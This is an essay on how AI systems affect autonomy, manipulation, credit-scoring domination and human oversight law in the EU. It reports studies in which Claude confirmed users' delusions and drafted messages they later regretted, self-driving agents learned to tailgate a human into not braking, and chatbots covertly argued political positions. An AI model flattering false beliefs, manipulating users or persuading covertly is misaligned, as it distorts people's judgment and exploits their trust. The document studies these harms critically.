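An ad can imply that someone has a certain trait, while a chatbot can spend two hours agreeing that they do. The largest study of such conversations, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, an assistant made by the AI company Anthropic, from one week in December 2025. The researchers were from Anthropic and the University of Toronto.

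The researchers call a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't true to her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. A person's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mostly measured "disempowerment potential", which is whether a conversation could lead to one of these outcomes. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The stronger model also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user regretting a message or acting on a false belief.

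| Category | What counts as severe | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI confirms a delusion or presents invented information | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgment distortion | The user systematically leaves moral judgment to the AI | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions and actions across different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

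The last column can exceed the one before it because the researchers also looked for signs of harm in moderate cases. Moderate or severe potential was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8% according to Sharma and colleagues and about 9.5% in the chart Anthropic published with its summary. It was below 1% in software development, the most common use. The 8% isn't comparable with the 1 in 1,300, which covers only severe cases.

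Some of the severe cases were about the user's own identity. Users told Claude that they were prophets or divine beings, Claude confirmed it in capital letters, and they built further claims on that. More often, the possible distortion concerned what other people were thinking or feeling. In other conversations, Claude wrote complete messages to partners and relatives, which users apparently sent unchanged. Some regretted it, using phrases such as "it wasn't me".

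Users mostly asked for this, and Anthropic stresses that they ceded their judgment voluntarily and Claude went along with it. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got more thumbs-up than average. Ratings fell below average where users appeared to have acted against their values, but not where they appeared to have adopted false beliefs. A company that trained its model to maximize such ratings would therefore risk rewarding disempowering replies. Sharma and colleagues tested one of the models that Anthropic uses to score answers in training, and found that it neither encouraged nor discouraged such replies to any great extent.

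The study also measured "authority projection", which is related to the idea that "computer knows best". In authority projection, a user treats the AI as a superior, for instance by submitting to its wisdom. Only about 1 in 3,900 conversations showed a severe form. The more strongly users did this, the more often their conversations showed disempowerment potential and signs of actual harm. This is only a correlation, and the same Claude model rated both authority projection and these outcomes from the same transcripts. The model also mistakenly flagged some conversations as authority projection when users had made the AI call *them* "Master".

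The severe rates are less exact than they look. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so rating a moderate case as severe counts as agreement. Moderate cases of action distortion outnumber severe ones by about fifty to one, so wrongly rating just 2% of the moderate cases as severe would double the severe rate. Sharma and colleagues say that their method doesn't yield precise estimates. They also calculate that 100 million conversations a day would include 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. This assumes that other chatbots and their users resemble Claude and its users, although the researchers expect large differences.

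The study could not follow anyone from one conversation to the next. The researchers would not see Mara change over a year, and they would learn that she regretted a message only if she came back and told Claude. This matters most for the empty cell in the table, because a search for regret would miss anyone who approves of how their values have shifted. Finding no cases in that week's conversations is therefore very weak evidence that AI does not change people's values.

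The study does not support alarm about the typical conversation, since most people seem to use Claude for matters that hardly affect how they understand themselves. The risk is higher in the rare conversations where people ask about their partners, their health or their own worth, and these should not be dismissed.

### Systems that help people reflect

An AI system that can persuade a person of a false view of herself might also help her reach a truer one. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of research in human-computer interaction, covers both possibilities. It draws on 102 papers published between 2013 and July 2025, selected from 325 records in a search of 15 conferences and journals. The review identifies six ways of defining the self and places the self's relations with AI on a scale from "separated" to "merged". It groups the risks into four areas: autonomy, identity and authorship,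 the capacity for relationships, and meaning-making.

The review maps what researchers discuss and doesn't estimate how often any of these harms occur. It covers systems ranging from simple scripted chatbots to large language models, so a worry about one may not apply to another. Its history of the field also includes much work with hopeful aims. The designer John Zimmerman proposed "design for the self", or making products that help people become who they want to be. Researchers studying the virtual world Second Life found users exploring gender and intimacy through their avatars, in ways that took effort and self-examination. Makers of fitness and mood trackers promised to reveal people's "true self" through data, but users often became anxious and self-critical.

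Sharma and colleagues count a conversation as free of value judgment distortion if the AI helps the user clarify her own values and offers several perspectives without imposing a judgment. They didn't measure how often chatbots give this kind of help. A chat about a spreadsheet also contains no distortion, so the fact that the large majority of conversations were harmless doesn't show that Claude helps people understand themselves.

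Wording is the hardest case, because when an AI system words something for people, they may or may not recognize the words as their own. One participant in Sim and colleagues' workshops on end-of-life care felt that the agent had put her feelings into words. Some of the people who sent Claude's messages to their partners felt that the words weren't theirs at all. Feeling recognized doesn't prove that a description is accurate, since people can also recognize themselves in a flattering label. The feeling is better evidence if the person had a real chance to reject the description. A chatbot could ask Mara to write down in her own words why she wants the flat, then offer her two or three competing accounts of what she wrote and let her cross out the wrong ones.

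This would annoy some people, who would rather have an answer than an exercise, and Sunstein would call it paternalistic to insist. It would also be the wrong priority for someone in immediate danger, who, as Sharma and colleagues accept, needs to be safe before anyone helps her clarify her values. Around 1 in 300 of the conversations with Claude showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis.

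## Freedom under systems that steer or decide

Mara may know why she wants the flat and still be unable to buy it, because the bank's model scores her below the cut-off. Whether the model makes her less free depends on what freedom is, which political philosophers disagree about.

### Three notions of freedom

On the simplest view, a person is free as long as nobody interferes with her. Isaiah Berlin called this negative liberty in his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*. His other concept, positive liberty, means being able to direct one's own life.

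Philip Pettit, who revived an older republican tradition, holds that people are free when nobody dominates them. A person is dominated when someone else has the power to interfere in their choices and they have no control over that power. The standard example is a slave with a kind master who never interferes. The slave is still dominated because he lives at the master's mercy, and he will probably take care to keep the master in a good mood. On the simplest view, however, he has lost nothing, because the master leaves him alone.

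| Notion of freedom | What counts as a loss | The bank refuses Mara | The bank approves Mara |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interference | Someone blocks her choice | Probably no loss, since the bank only declines to help her | No loss |
| Directing one's own life | She can't shape her life by her own aims | A loss, and a larger one if she can't learn what to change | No loss |
| No domination | Someone has power over her that she can't control | A loss, if she can't hold the bank to account or go elsewhere | The same loss |

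The first row is open to dispute. A friend who won't lend Mara money doesn't interfere with her, and a bank that refuses her doesn't seem to either. Berlin allowed that poverty can count as a lack of negative liberty, but only for someone who believes that other people's arrangements cause it. Yeung (2017), in *‘Hypernudge’*, goes further and classes automated credit decisions as a "coercive" form of design, because the system decides with no human intervention beyond data input. That stretches the word, because a coercer wants his victim to do something, and the bank doesn't mind what Mara does after it refuses her.

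Positive liberty better explains why a refusal without reasons is worse than one with them. If the bank told Mara that her debts were too high for her income, she could pay some off and apply again. But Berlin thought positive liberty was dangerous, because people who claim to know someone's "real" self can coerce her in the name of her own freedom. A savings agent that overrode Mara's decision because it had inferred what she truly wanted would be a small example of this danger.

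### What manipulation is

The bank makes decisions about Mara, but her savings agent could also steer her own decisions. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decision-making by targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to understand what was affecting their decision.

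Suppose the agent's maker wants Mara to keep a fund that pays the maker commission. It could persuade her by giving her reasons she can evaluate, such as the fund's record. It could coerce her by adding an exit fee so large that staying is her only rational option. In both cases, Mara could see how the maker was influencing her. The maker would be manipulating her if it learned from her records that she agrees to anything labeled "safe" after a day of bad news, and then asked her on such a day to keep the "safe" fund. Lying about the fund's fees would also be manipulation, since Susser and colleagues treat deception as a special case of it.

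A nudge, as Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein define it, changes how a choice is presented so that people's behavior shifts predictably, without forbidding anything or significantly changing their economic incentives. Susser and colleagues think only some nudges are manipulative. A nutrition label isn't, because it is in plain view and helps people think. A cafeteria that puts the salad at eye level is plausibly manipulating its customers, because the arrangement relies on a bias they don't notice, though Susser and colleagues add that the manipulation may still be justified.

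They also hold that manipulation does harm even when it makes people better off. If a bad habit you had fought all your life disappeared overnight, you would be glad, but you might also be confused and suspicious about what had happened to you. Manipulation harms the process of deciding, so it mainly threatens positive liberty. It leaves all of Mara's options open, so someone who cares only about interference has trouble saying what is wrong with it.

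Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation has to be hidden. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) treats covertness as common but not necessary, and cites Michael Klenk's argument that there are counterexamples. A companion chatbot might tell a lonely user that it will be sad if she logs off, and she might stay even though she recognizes the guilt trip. Susser and colleagues would call this a failed attempt to hide the influence, because once she knows about it she can take it into account. That is a good answer for people who can resist influence once they notice it, but some people can't.

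### Nudges that adjust to each person

Yeung coined "hypernudge" for a nudge that software continually adjusts to the individual. She compares Google Maps with a speed hump, neither of which forces a driver to do anything. The hump is the same for everyone, including ambulances, while the app tracks the driver and suggests a new route as soon as the driver ignores the last one. The app also adjusts to trends across all its users and sends data back to the company, which can use them for other purposes. Software can also reach far more people than a hump, which affects a car or two at a time. A single change by Facebook can affect millions of people at once.

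Not every hypernudge is manipulative. A driver who opens Google Maps wants directions and knows she is getting them. But Mara's agent would be manipulating her if it reordered her list of funds every morning based on which order had made her click on the expensive ones. Yeung doubts that users' consent solves the problem. Mara might well have agreed to "personalized suggestions" when she signed up, without knowing they would work like this.

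### Facebook's experiment on emotions

In January 2012, Facebook altered what 689,003 people saw in their News Feed, the selection of friends' posts on its main page. In *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) tested whether emotions spread between people who don't meet. For a week, the software hid some posts containing positive words from one group and some posts containing negative words from another. At each viewing, a post of the targeted kind had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden, depending on the user's ID number. Two control groups had a similar share of posts hidden at random.

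People who saw fewer positive posts used one fewer positive word per thousand they wrote. Participants wrote roughly 200 words each that week, so at this rate an average user would write one fewer positive word every five weeks. All the effects on emotional words were tiny, between 0.001 and 0.02 standard deviations. People who saw fewer positive posts also wrote 3.3% fewer words overall, which was a larger change.

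Critics called this a mass experiment in emotional manipulation, but it only partly fits Susser and colleagues' definition. It was deliberate and hidden, and it relied on moods spreading without people's awareness. However, Facebook wasn't steering anyone toward a particular decision, and it chose its subjects by ID number rather than for any weakness.

The complaint about consent is stronger. The researchers counted users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor-in-chief, Inder Verma, accepted that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the federal rules on research subjects. But he called it "a matter of concern" that users may not have had a proper chance to consent or opt out.

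An influence this weak can hardly have damaged anyone's ability to decide. Users could still object that Facebook had the power to do this to them, and that they learned about it only because the researchers published a paper. That is an objection to domination, and it would stand even if the experiment had had no effect.

### The car that tailgates

*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes an imaginary case in which a machine seems to manipulate someone without any person intending it. Two self-driving cars follow each other along a road too narrow for passing. They learn by trial and error, with a reward for arriving quickly and a small penalty for getting too close to the car in front. Adam, in the first car, often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars down, but he doesn't brake when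 the second car is very close, for fear of a collision. The second car therefore learns to tailgate, because the penalty is smaller than the reward it loses when Adam brakes. When it snows and Adam has good reason to slow down, he doesn't dare to brake because the second car is so close.

The cars don't manipulate Adam under Susser and colleagues' definition, although El Mhamdi and colleagues use that word. One reason is that the cars lack intention. Another is that Adam knows exactly why he isn't braking, because he can see the other car in his mirror. He is still formally in full control of his car, but not braking has become his only sensible option, which is much closer to coercion. He may not know that his own braking taught the car to tailgate, but he can feel trapped without knowing that.

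People may also adapt. In the driving experiments in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025), an autonomous car at first got human drivers to slow down or yield, but over repeated encounters the drivers learned to pass it. The study had only 12 in-person participants, plus an online group, and a driver who misjudges a tailgating car on a snowy road may crash before having a chance to adapt.

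### Whether manipulation needs an intention

In other cases the influence is hidden and nobody intended it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) concludes that, without an agreed definition of manipulation and reliable ways to measure it, nobody can rule out that AI systems learn to manipulate people without their designers intending it. The mechanism is the same as with the tailgating car. If developers reward a system for clicks or high ratings, and hidden pressure on users produces them, training will favor that pressure. In Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude, users gave above-average ratings to conversations with a higher potential to disempower them, which suggests how this could start.

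Susser and colleagues say that manipulation requires intention, which makes sense if the word is meant to accuse someone. But by their own account, the harm is that people act toward ends they haven't chosen or for reasons they can't recognize. Mara suffers that harm whether a product manager planned the bad-news prompt or an algorithm produced it without anyone planning it. It is therefore better to say that a system without intentions can do what a manipulator does, and to treat blame as a separate question. A company that notices the pattern and keeps it because it is profitable can no longer claim that it never meant to influence her.

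### How strong the influence is

Cambridge Analytica, a firm that claimed to tailor political ads to voters' personalities, caused much of the alarm about online manipulation. The boldest claims for microtargeted advertising usually came from people selling it, and research has found modest effects at most.

In experiments, conversations with chatbots persuade people more than written messages do. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), adults in the UK talked with a language model instructed to change their minds on a political issue. Talking with GPT-4o moved their views 41% more than reading a message written by the same model, and with GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of the GPT-4o conversations remained. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects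 on people's actions as well as their views.

Participants in such experiments have agreed to discuss politics with a chatbot, which few people do in ordinary life. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own assistant and had 3,160 people use it, first for four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the topic came up naturally. The others used an unmodified assistant, and at the end some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly challenged their view.

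| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |

After five weeks, only a third of the hidden persuader's users had had a conversation that mentioned basic income. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested topics to the home page, but the share reached only 60%. This limited exposure explains only part of the weak result. Even if the whole effect came from that 60%, it averaged about 0.06 standard deviations among them, only a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. Passing remarks apparently change people's views much less than arguments do.

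This is more reassuring about a general assistant that brings politics into unrelated conversations than about Mara's savings agent, which doesn't have to wait for her to mention savings. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which had instructions to present social media either favorably or in a balanced way. The favorable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, five times as much as the eight weeks of hidden persuasion, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. This experiment is probably the better model for an agent that earns commission, because the user has come to discuss the topic on which the agent is biased.

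The open conversation, which had the largest effect, isn't manipulation under Susser and colleagues' definition, because people could see that the chatbot was arguing with them. It can still be harmful. In Jones and colleagues' study, people who got no feedback were about as likely to believe a model that argued for wrong answers as one that argued for right ones. But critics and regulators can at least see open persuasion. People noticed, for example, when the chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball in May 2025.

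### Power over people whom a system treats well

The bank's model doesn't need to persuade Mara of anything, so it makes no difference to her how persuasive AI is. The worry about systems that decide is domination, and the argument runs as follows:

1. Someone dominates a person if they can interfere in her important choices and neither she nor anyone acting for her can make them answer for it.
2. Whoever runs a system that decides about people can change its decisions, for example by moving a cut-off.
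3. Many of the people it decides about can't find out how it works, contest the result or go elsewhere.
4. So whoever runs the system dominates those people, even if it treats them well.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which is true in some cases but not others. If ten banks in Mara's city each judged applicants in their own way, no single bank would have much power over her, and it would hardly matter that refusing a loan isn't interference in the ordinary sense. If all ten bought their scores from one company, that company could prevent her from owning a home.

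In *What is AI Ethics?*, Alpsancar (2023) supports the premise with the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt's comparison of law and technology. In a democracy, citizens have a say in the laws, can disobey them and can contest them in court. A driver can run a red light to help someone lying in the road and defend herself afterwards. Technical rules usually allow none of this. If the bank's form has no field for "I sold those shares because my father fell ill", Mara can't enter it, and she may never find out who left the field out. Alpsancar adds that people can in theory refuse to use a technology, but not in practice once everyone else relies on it. The comparison is somewhat unfair to banks, because courts can punish them for discrimination. A bank has less power where laws against discrimination exist and someone enforces them.

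Mara can lose some freedom even if the bank approves her mortgage. If she wants to remortgage in five years, she might turn down a year at home with her father because a gap in her income could lower her score, and avoid moving money around in case that lowers it too. Nobody has told her to do any of this, and she may be wrong about what affects her score. But she is arranging her life around the power of a bank that has treated her well so far, like the slave who watches his master's mood.

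### Machines and bureaucracies

The argument about domination concerns whoever runs the scoring model. The bank chose the model, set the cut-off and could change either tomorrow. One objection is that a machine can't dominate anybody, because domination is a relation between agents and a model has no will. This is right about the model, but it doesn't apply to the bank.

The objection has more force when responsibility is spread out. One company may supply the data and another the model, while the bank's staff understand neither. If nobody could change the system, Mara would be unlucky rather than dominated, as if her flat stood on a flood plain, but someone can nearly always switch the system off. More often, several organizations have some power over the result and each can send her to the next. The domination is then harder to end because she has nobody to hold to account.

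Ordinary bureaucracies have always done this too. Fifty years ago a bank manager could have turned Mara down because he disliked her accent, without telling her why. The argument applies equally to him, so it doesn't show that AI has brought a new kind of unfreedom. In some ways a model is easier to control than he was. An auditor can run 10,000 invented applicants through it and change only the address, which nobody could have done with the manager.

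Two differences do make the model worse. An official can bend a rule that makes no sense for the person in front of him, but a model can't unless its designers provided for that case. A prejudiced manager controlled only one branch, so Mara could go to another, but when a bank changes its model, decisions change at every branch the same day. How much AI adds to domination therefore depends largely on whether outsiders can inspect the model and whether anyone has to act on what they find.

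### Danaher on rule by algorithm

Governments use such systems too, and people can't take their business to another government. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher argues that this threatens the legitimacy of public decisions. He models his argument on David Estlund's case against rule by experts, in which someone who knows better than others doesn't thereby gain the right to rule them. Danaher's argument has roughly these steps:

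1. A public decision is legitimate only if the people it binds can take part in the procedure behind it and understand that procedure.
2. Algorithms leave people less room to do either, because they are often secret and, even when public, can be too complex to follow.
3. So relying on them threatens the legitimacy of public decisions, even if they decide better than officials.

Anyone who judges procedures only by their results will reject the first premise. They would say that if an algorithm wrongly denied benefits to half as many people as officials did, it would be perverse to go back to the officials. But people have a duty to obey the state, which they don't have toward a savings agent, so Darwall's objection to Raz matters much more here than it did for delegation. Darwall argued that doing better by following someone is the wrong kind of reason for them to have authority over you.

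Danaher considers both resisting such systems and accommodating them, for example by helping people understand and monitor them. He doubts that either approach will work unless people give up other things they value, such as accurate decisions. In later work, he argues that algorithms can also extend freedom.

A more damaging reply is that few citizens understand the tax code either, yet few conclude that taxes are illegitimate. So the first premise can't require every citizen to understand every rule. It could more plausibly require that someone can explain a rule to the people it binds, and that their representatives can change it. The tax code meets that standard, since a taxpayer who can't follow it can hire an accountant who can. But if a machine-learning model picks her for an audit, there may be no one she can hire to explain why.

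## Whether human approval and a right of appeal restore control

Banks and governments usually answer these worries by pointing out that a person approves each decision. They argue that people remain in charge of lending, for example, because the model only makes a recommendation and a loan officer signs the decision. An applicant who thinks the officer got it wrong can appeal.

The officer who handles Mara's application controls the outcome only if he has enough information to see that a score is wrong, time to look for errors, and the skill to judge what he finds. He also needs the authority to reject the score without suffering for it, and a view that the score hasn't already shaped. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), written by a technology executive, also uses a credit officer as an example, and points out that a signature shows who was accountable but not who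 shaped the decision.

### Green's survey of oversight rules

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) collects 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other official documents that call for people to oversee algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

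Green makes two objections to rules that require people to oversee algorithms. The first is that most research suggests people can't do this job. The second is that because the rules seem to provide a safeguard, they make it easier to adopt a bad algorithm and to blame frontline staff when it fails. For example, after Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "a horrible investigation", even though by his own account the system was wrong 96% of the time.

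### What the loan officer would need

The officer knows only what the bank collects, so he can't see why Mara sold her shares. Regulators often suggest explaining each score to people like him, but explanations have shown little benefit in tests. In some studies that Green reviews, explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more.

Reviewers also have little time. Suppose a reviewer handles 60 applications in an eight-hour day, which leaves eight minutes for each. Agreeing with the system's score takes one minute, while disagreeing means finding evidence and perhaps writing a justification. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore holds that where employers measure how many cases overseers get through, overseers need to be able to override a system without harming their careers.

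It is harder to give loan officers the skill to catch the model's mistakes, because the bank presumably bought the model for predicting repayment better than they do. Green takes this point from Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 called the job of monitoring such a system "an impossible task". Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

The authority to override recommendations doesn't solve the problem by itself. American judges are free to ignore the risk scores that help them decide whom to release before trial. According to Green, judges in several places frequently overrode recommendations to release people, which raised detention rates. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

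An independent view may be the hardest condition to meet. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose between job candidates for 16 occupations, some of them with recommendations from a simulated AI system. The candidates' résumés were of similar quality but signaled different races. People who saw no recommendations, or recommendations that favored no race, picked candidates of each race at equal rates. When the AI favored one race, participants favored it too, in up to 90% of cases.

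The participants weren't professional recruiters, nobody's job was at stake, and 90% was the highest rate, not the typical one. But the design shows why an approver can miss a serious fault. Since the candidates were about equally good, following the AI was reasonable in any single case. The bias showed only across many cases, and someone who approves one file at a time has no reason to notice it. Even a skilled loan officer with plenty of time could approve a hundred refusals that are each defensible but together amount to discrimination.

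More thorough checking doesn't necessarily help either. In one of the two studies in *Confirmation bias* (2025), people researched an AI system's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

Despite these results, human approval may still work in some settings. Green mentions an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. He also cites evidence that people do better if they make a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's. Mara's bank could hide the score until the officer has recorded his own assessment, although it would then lose much of the time the model saves. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks, so researchers still know little about how people oversee AI at work.

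### The person who approves and the person decided about

Suppose the bank now gives the officer an hour for each application, has him assess it before he sees the score, and lets him overrule the model freely. He now controls the decision, but Mara still has no control over it, because she doesn't know why he refused her and can't correct what he got wrong.

Letting an official override a system's recommendation does not necessarily give the person affected any control over the decision. When American judges overrode recommendations to release defendants, they used the discretion that many oversight rules protect, and the defendants stayed in jail.

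*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a test of human control based on "tracking" and "tracing". A system passes if its behavior responds to a human's reasons and if someone can trace that behavior to a person who understood and could influence it. The bank's system could pass with the officer as the human in both parts. Mara would at least know whom to blame, but the test doesn't require the system to respond to *her* reasons. For that, she needs an explanation she can use, a chance to answer it, and someone who has to consider her answer.

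### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if a law authorizes it, or if the person explicitly consents. Where the company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can contest the decision, give her point of view and demand that a human intervene.

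Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If any human involvement took a decision outside Article 22, a bank could avoid the rule by having an officer sign whatever the model recommends. European data protection regulators say that token involvement doesn't count, but a loan applicant can rarely tell how carefully the officer reviewed the application.

The EU's Court of Justice closed part of this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her what her score was and roughly how it calculated scores, but cited trade secrecy when she asked which factors it used and how it weighted them. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions. The German court saw that she could be left without an explanation from either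 company, because SCHUFA would owe her none if it hadn't decided anything, and the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

The Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, the judges relied on the German court's description of how closely lenders followed SCHUFA's scores. A score that a lender in practice treats as one factor among several may therefore not count as a decision.

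### The right to an explanation

In February 2025, the Court of Justice decided what such an explanation must contain, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how the agency had used her data to reach its result. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result could be. An agency that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the regulator or the court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

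This kind of explanation is more useful to an applicant than to the officer. The applicant mainly needs to know what to dispute or change, and she can learn that from "with €4,000 less debt you would have passed" even if she understands nothing else about the model. The officer needs to know whether the score is right, and explanations have a poor record of helping with that.

### Oversight and explanation in the AI Act

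Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is mainly about the officer. It requires the makers of high-risk systems, including most credit scoring, to design them so that people can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias and override them. Article 26 adds that whoever uses such a system must assign competent people to oversee it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that the duty to make overseers aware of automation bias falls on the maker, although the bias also has causes that only the organization using the system controls. For example, only the bank can give its officers more than eight minutes per application.

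Article 86 applies when a decision based on a high-risk system's output significantly affects a person in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask the organization that made the decision to explain the system's role and the decision's main elements. Unlike Article 22, Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be *solely* automated, so it also covers cases where an officer really did decide. But it doesn't give her a right to have the decision reconsidered.

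### How the rules stand after the 2026 amendments

According to Digital Policy Alert, amendments to the AI Act came into force on July 27, 2026. They postponed the duties for systems such as credit scoring, including those in Article 14, to December 2027. It is less clear whether Article 86 is also postponed. That article is in a different chapter, but it covers only systems that the postponed rules define as high-risk, so a bank could argue that nobody can rely on it before December 2027.

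The GDPR's Article 22 still applies in its original form. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting it as a list of conditions under which companies may automate decisions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would replace a prohibition that allows only limited exceptions, and feared that human intervention would become a formality. Member states seem to have been wary too, since their first compromise text appeared to drop the restructuring, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

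The Council of the EU's June 2026 draft, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), kept a smaller change, under which an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. That would make it easier for Mara's bank to do without the loan officer, although Mara could still ask for a person afterwards. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on October 21, and White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that talks with Parliament come next. Two weeks earlier, Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, described the camps in Parliament as still far apart.

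### What Mara can demand

Suppose that Mara lives in the EU and the bank has just refused her mortgage.

| What she can demand | From whom | When | What it could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of the refusal, and of any automated processing it was based on | The bank | Now, under the EU's Mortgage Credit Directive | She learns that a model may have played a part |
| A copy of her data, and correction of errors | The bank, and any agency that scored her | Now | An outdated income figure, and so perhaps her score |
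| An account of how her data led to the score | Whoever made the automated decision | Now, if Article 22 applies | What she disputes, or changes before she applies again |
| A person to hear her side and reconsider | Whoever made the automated decision | Now, if Article 22 applies | The refusal, if that person has the power to reverse it |
| An explanation of the model's role | The bank | Probably from December 2027 | What she knows about the decision, even if an officer made it |
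| An investigation | The data protection authority | Now | How the bank handles data, though the authority can't make it lend to her |

Correcting errors helps only if the data are wrong. Every figure in Mara's file is accurate, but her reserves look low because her agent moved her cash into a fund. She needs a person to look at the fund and agree that the money is there, and she has a right to that review only if Article 22 applies.

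It is uncertain whether Article 22 covers the applicant. The bank refuses most people who score below the cut-off but approves some, and it can cite those approvals as evidence that its officers decide for themselves. If the bank is right, Article 22 doesn't apply, and she can't insist that anyone hear her side. The officer's review, which was supposed to protect her from the machine, would then reduce her rights against it. To prove the bank wrong, she would need to know how often officers approve people with scores like hers, and only the bank has those figures.

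If an outside agency calculated the score, the SCHUFA ruling may help her, but mainly against the agency. Someone at the agency can review the score but can't grant a mortgage, so she would have to take the new score back to the bank. Even if the bank reconsiders, it can look at the fund, listen to her and lawfully refuse her again, and by then someone else may have bought the flat.

### Who bears the burden of an appeal

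Green objects that, even with a right to human review, people must seek help themselves after a decision has harmed them. Many don't know they have the right or can't afford to use it, and the process can be slow. The woman in the SCHUFA case complained to the regulator in October 2018. It rejected her complaint in June 2020, and the Court of Justice didn't rule until December 2023. That ruling only interpreted the law, and her case then went back to the German court.

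Appeals also tend to leave the system unchanged. Suppose the bank's model wrongly refuses mortgages to 1,000 people in a year, 50 of them appeal and 30 win. The other 970 still have no mortgage, and the model will refuse similar people next year. The bank may cite the 30 successful appeals as proof that its safeguards work.

This is a good objection to relying on appeals alone, but appeals can achieve more than it suggests. The SCHUFA case began with one woman's refused loan and changed the legal position of credit agencies across the EU. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling gives companies a reason to avoid models whose results they can't explain. An appeal could also get Mara's application reconsidered now, whereas a better model next year would come too late for the flat she wants.

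Appeals are much less reliable for finding out what is wrong with a model. People who appeal are probably more confident than average and have more free time and better advice. If the bank corrected only the faults they reported, it would improve the model mostly for people like them. To find out how often the model is wrong, it would have to recheck a random sample of all refusals, including those that nobody appealed.

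## Why no single moment is right for ethical review

Rechecking a random sample of refusals would show the bank what its model gets wrong, but only after the model has refused people for months. The bank could have changed the model easily before installing it, but it had no refusals to check then. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, called this problem the dilemma of control in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980).

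### Collingridge's argument

To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people have to know about them and be able to change the technology. Collingridge thought they can rarely do both at once. In 1908 it was easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. Now everyone knows about the pollution, but cars are very hard to change. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, points out that Collingridge never set the dilemma out as a formal argument. It can be put like this:

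1. Early in a technology's life, nobody knows enough about its harmful effects to justify changing it.
2. Once the effects are plain, changing it is slow and expensive.
3. No moment in between offers enough knowledge and enough control.
4. So whenever people review a technology, they lack either the knowledge or the control they need.

*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) notes that Collingridge never claimed the dilemma was insurmountable, and that much of his work is about ways around it.

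### What reviewers can know early

Reviewers often can't foresee specific effects. According to *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), many risks of generative AI became apparent only after companies had deployed it widely. Effects on autonomy are especially hard to see early because they depend on what people do over many years.

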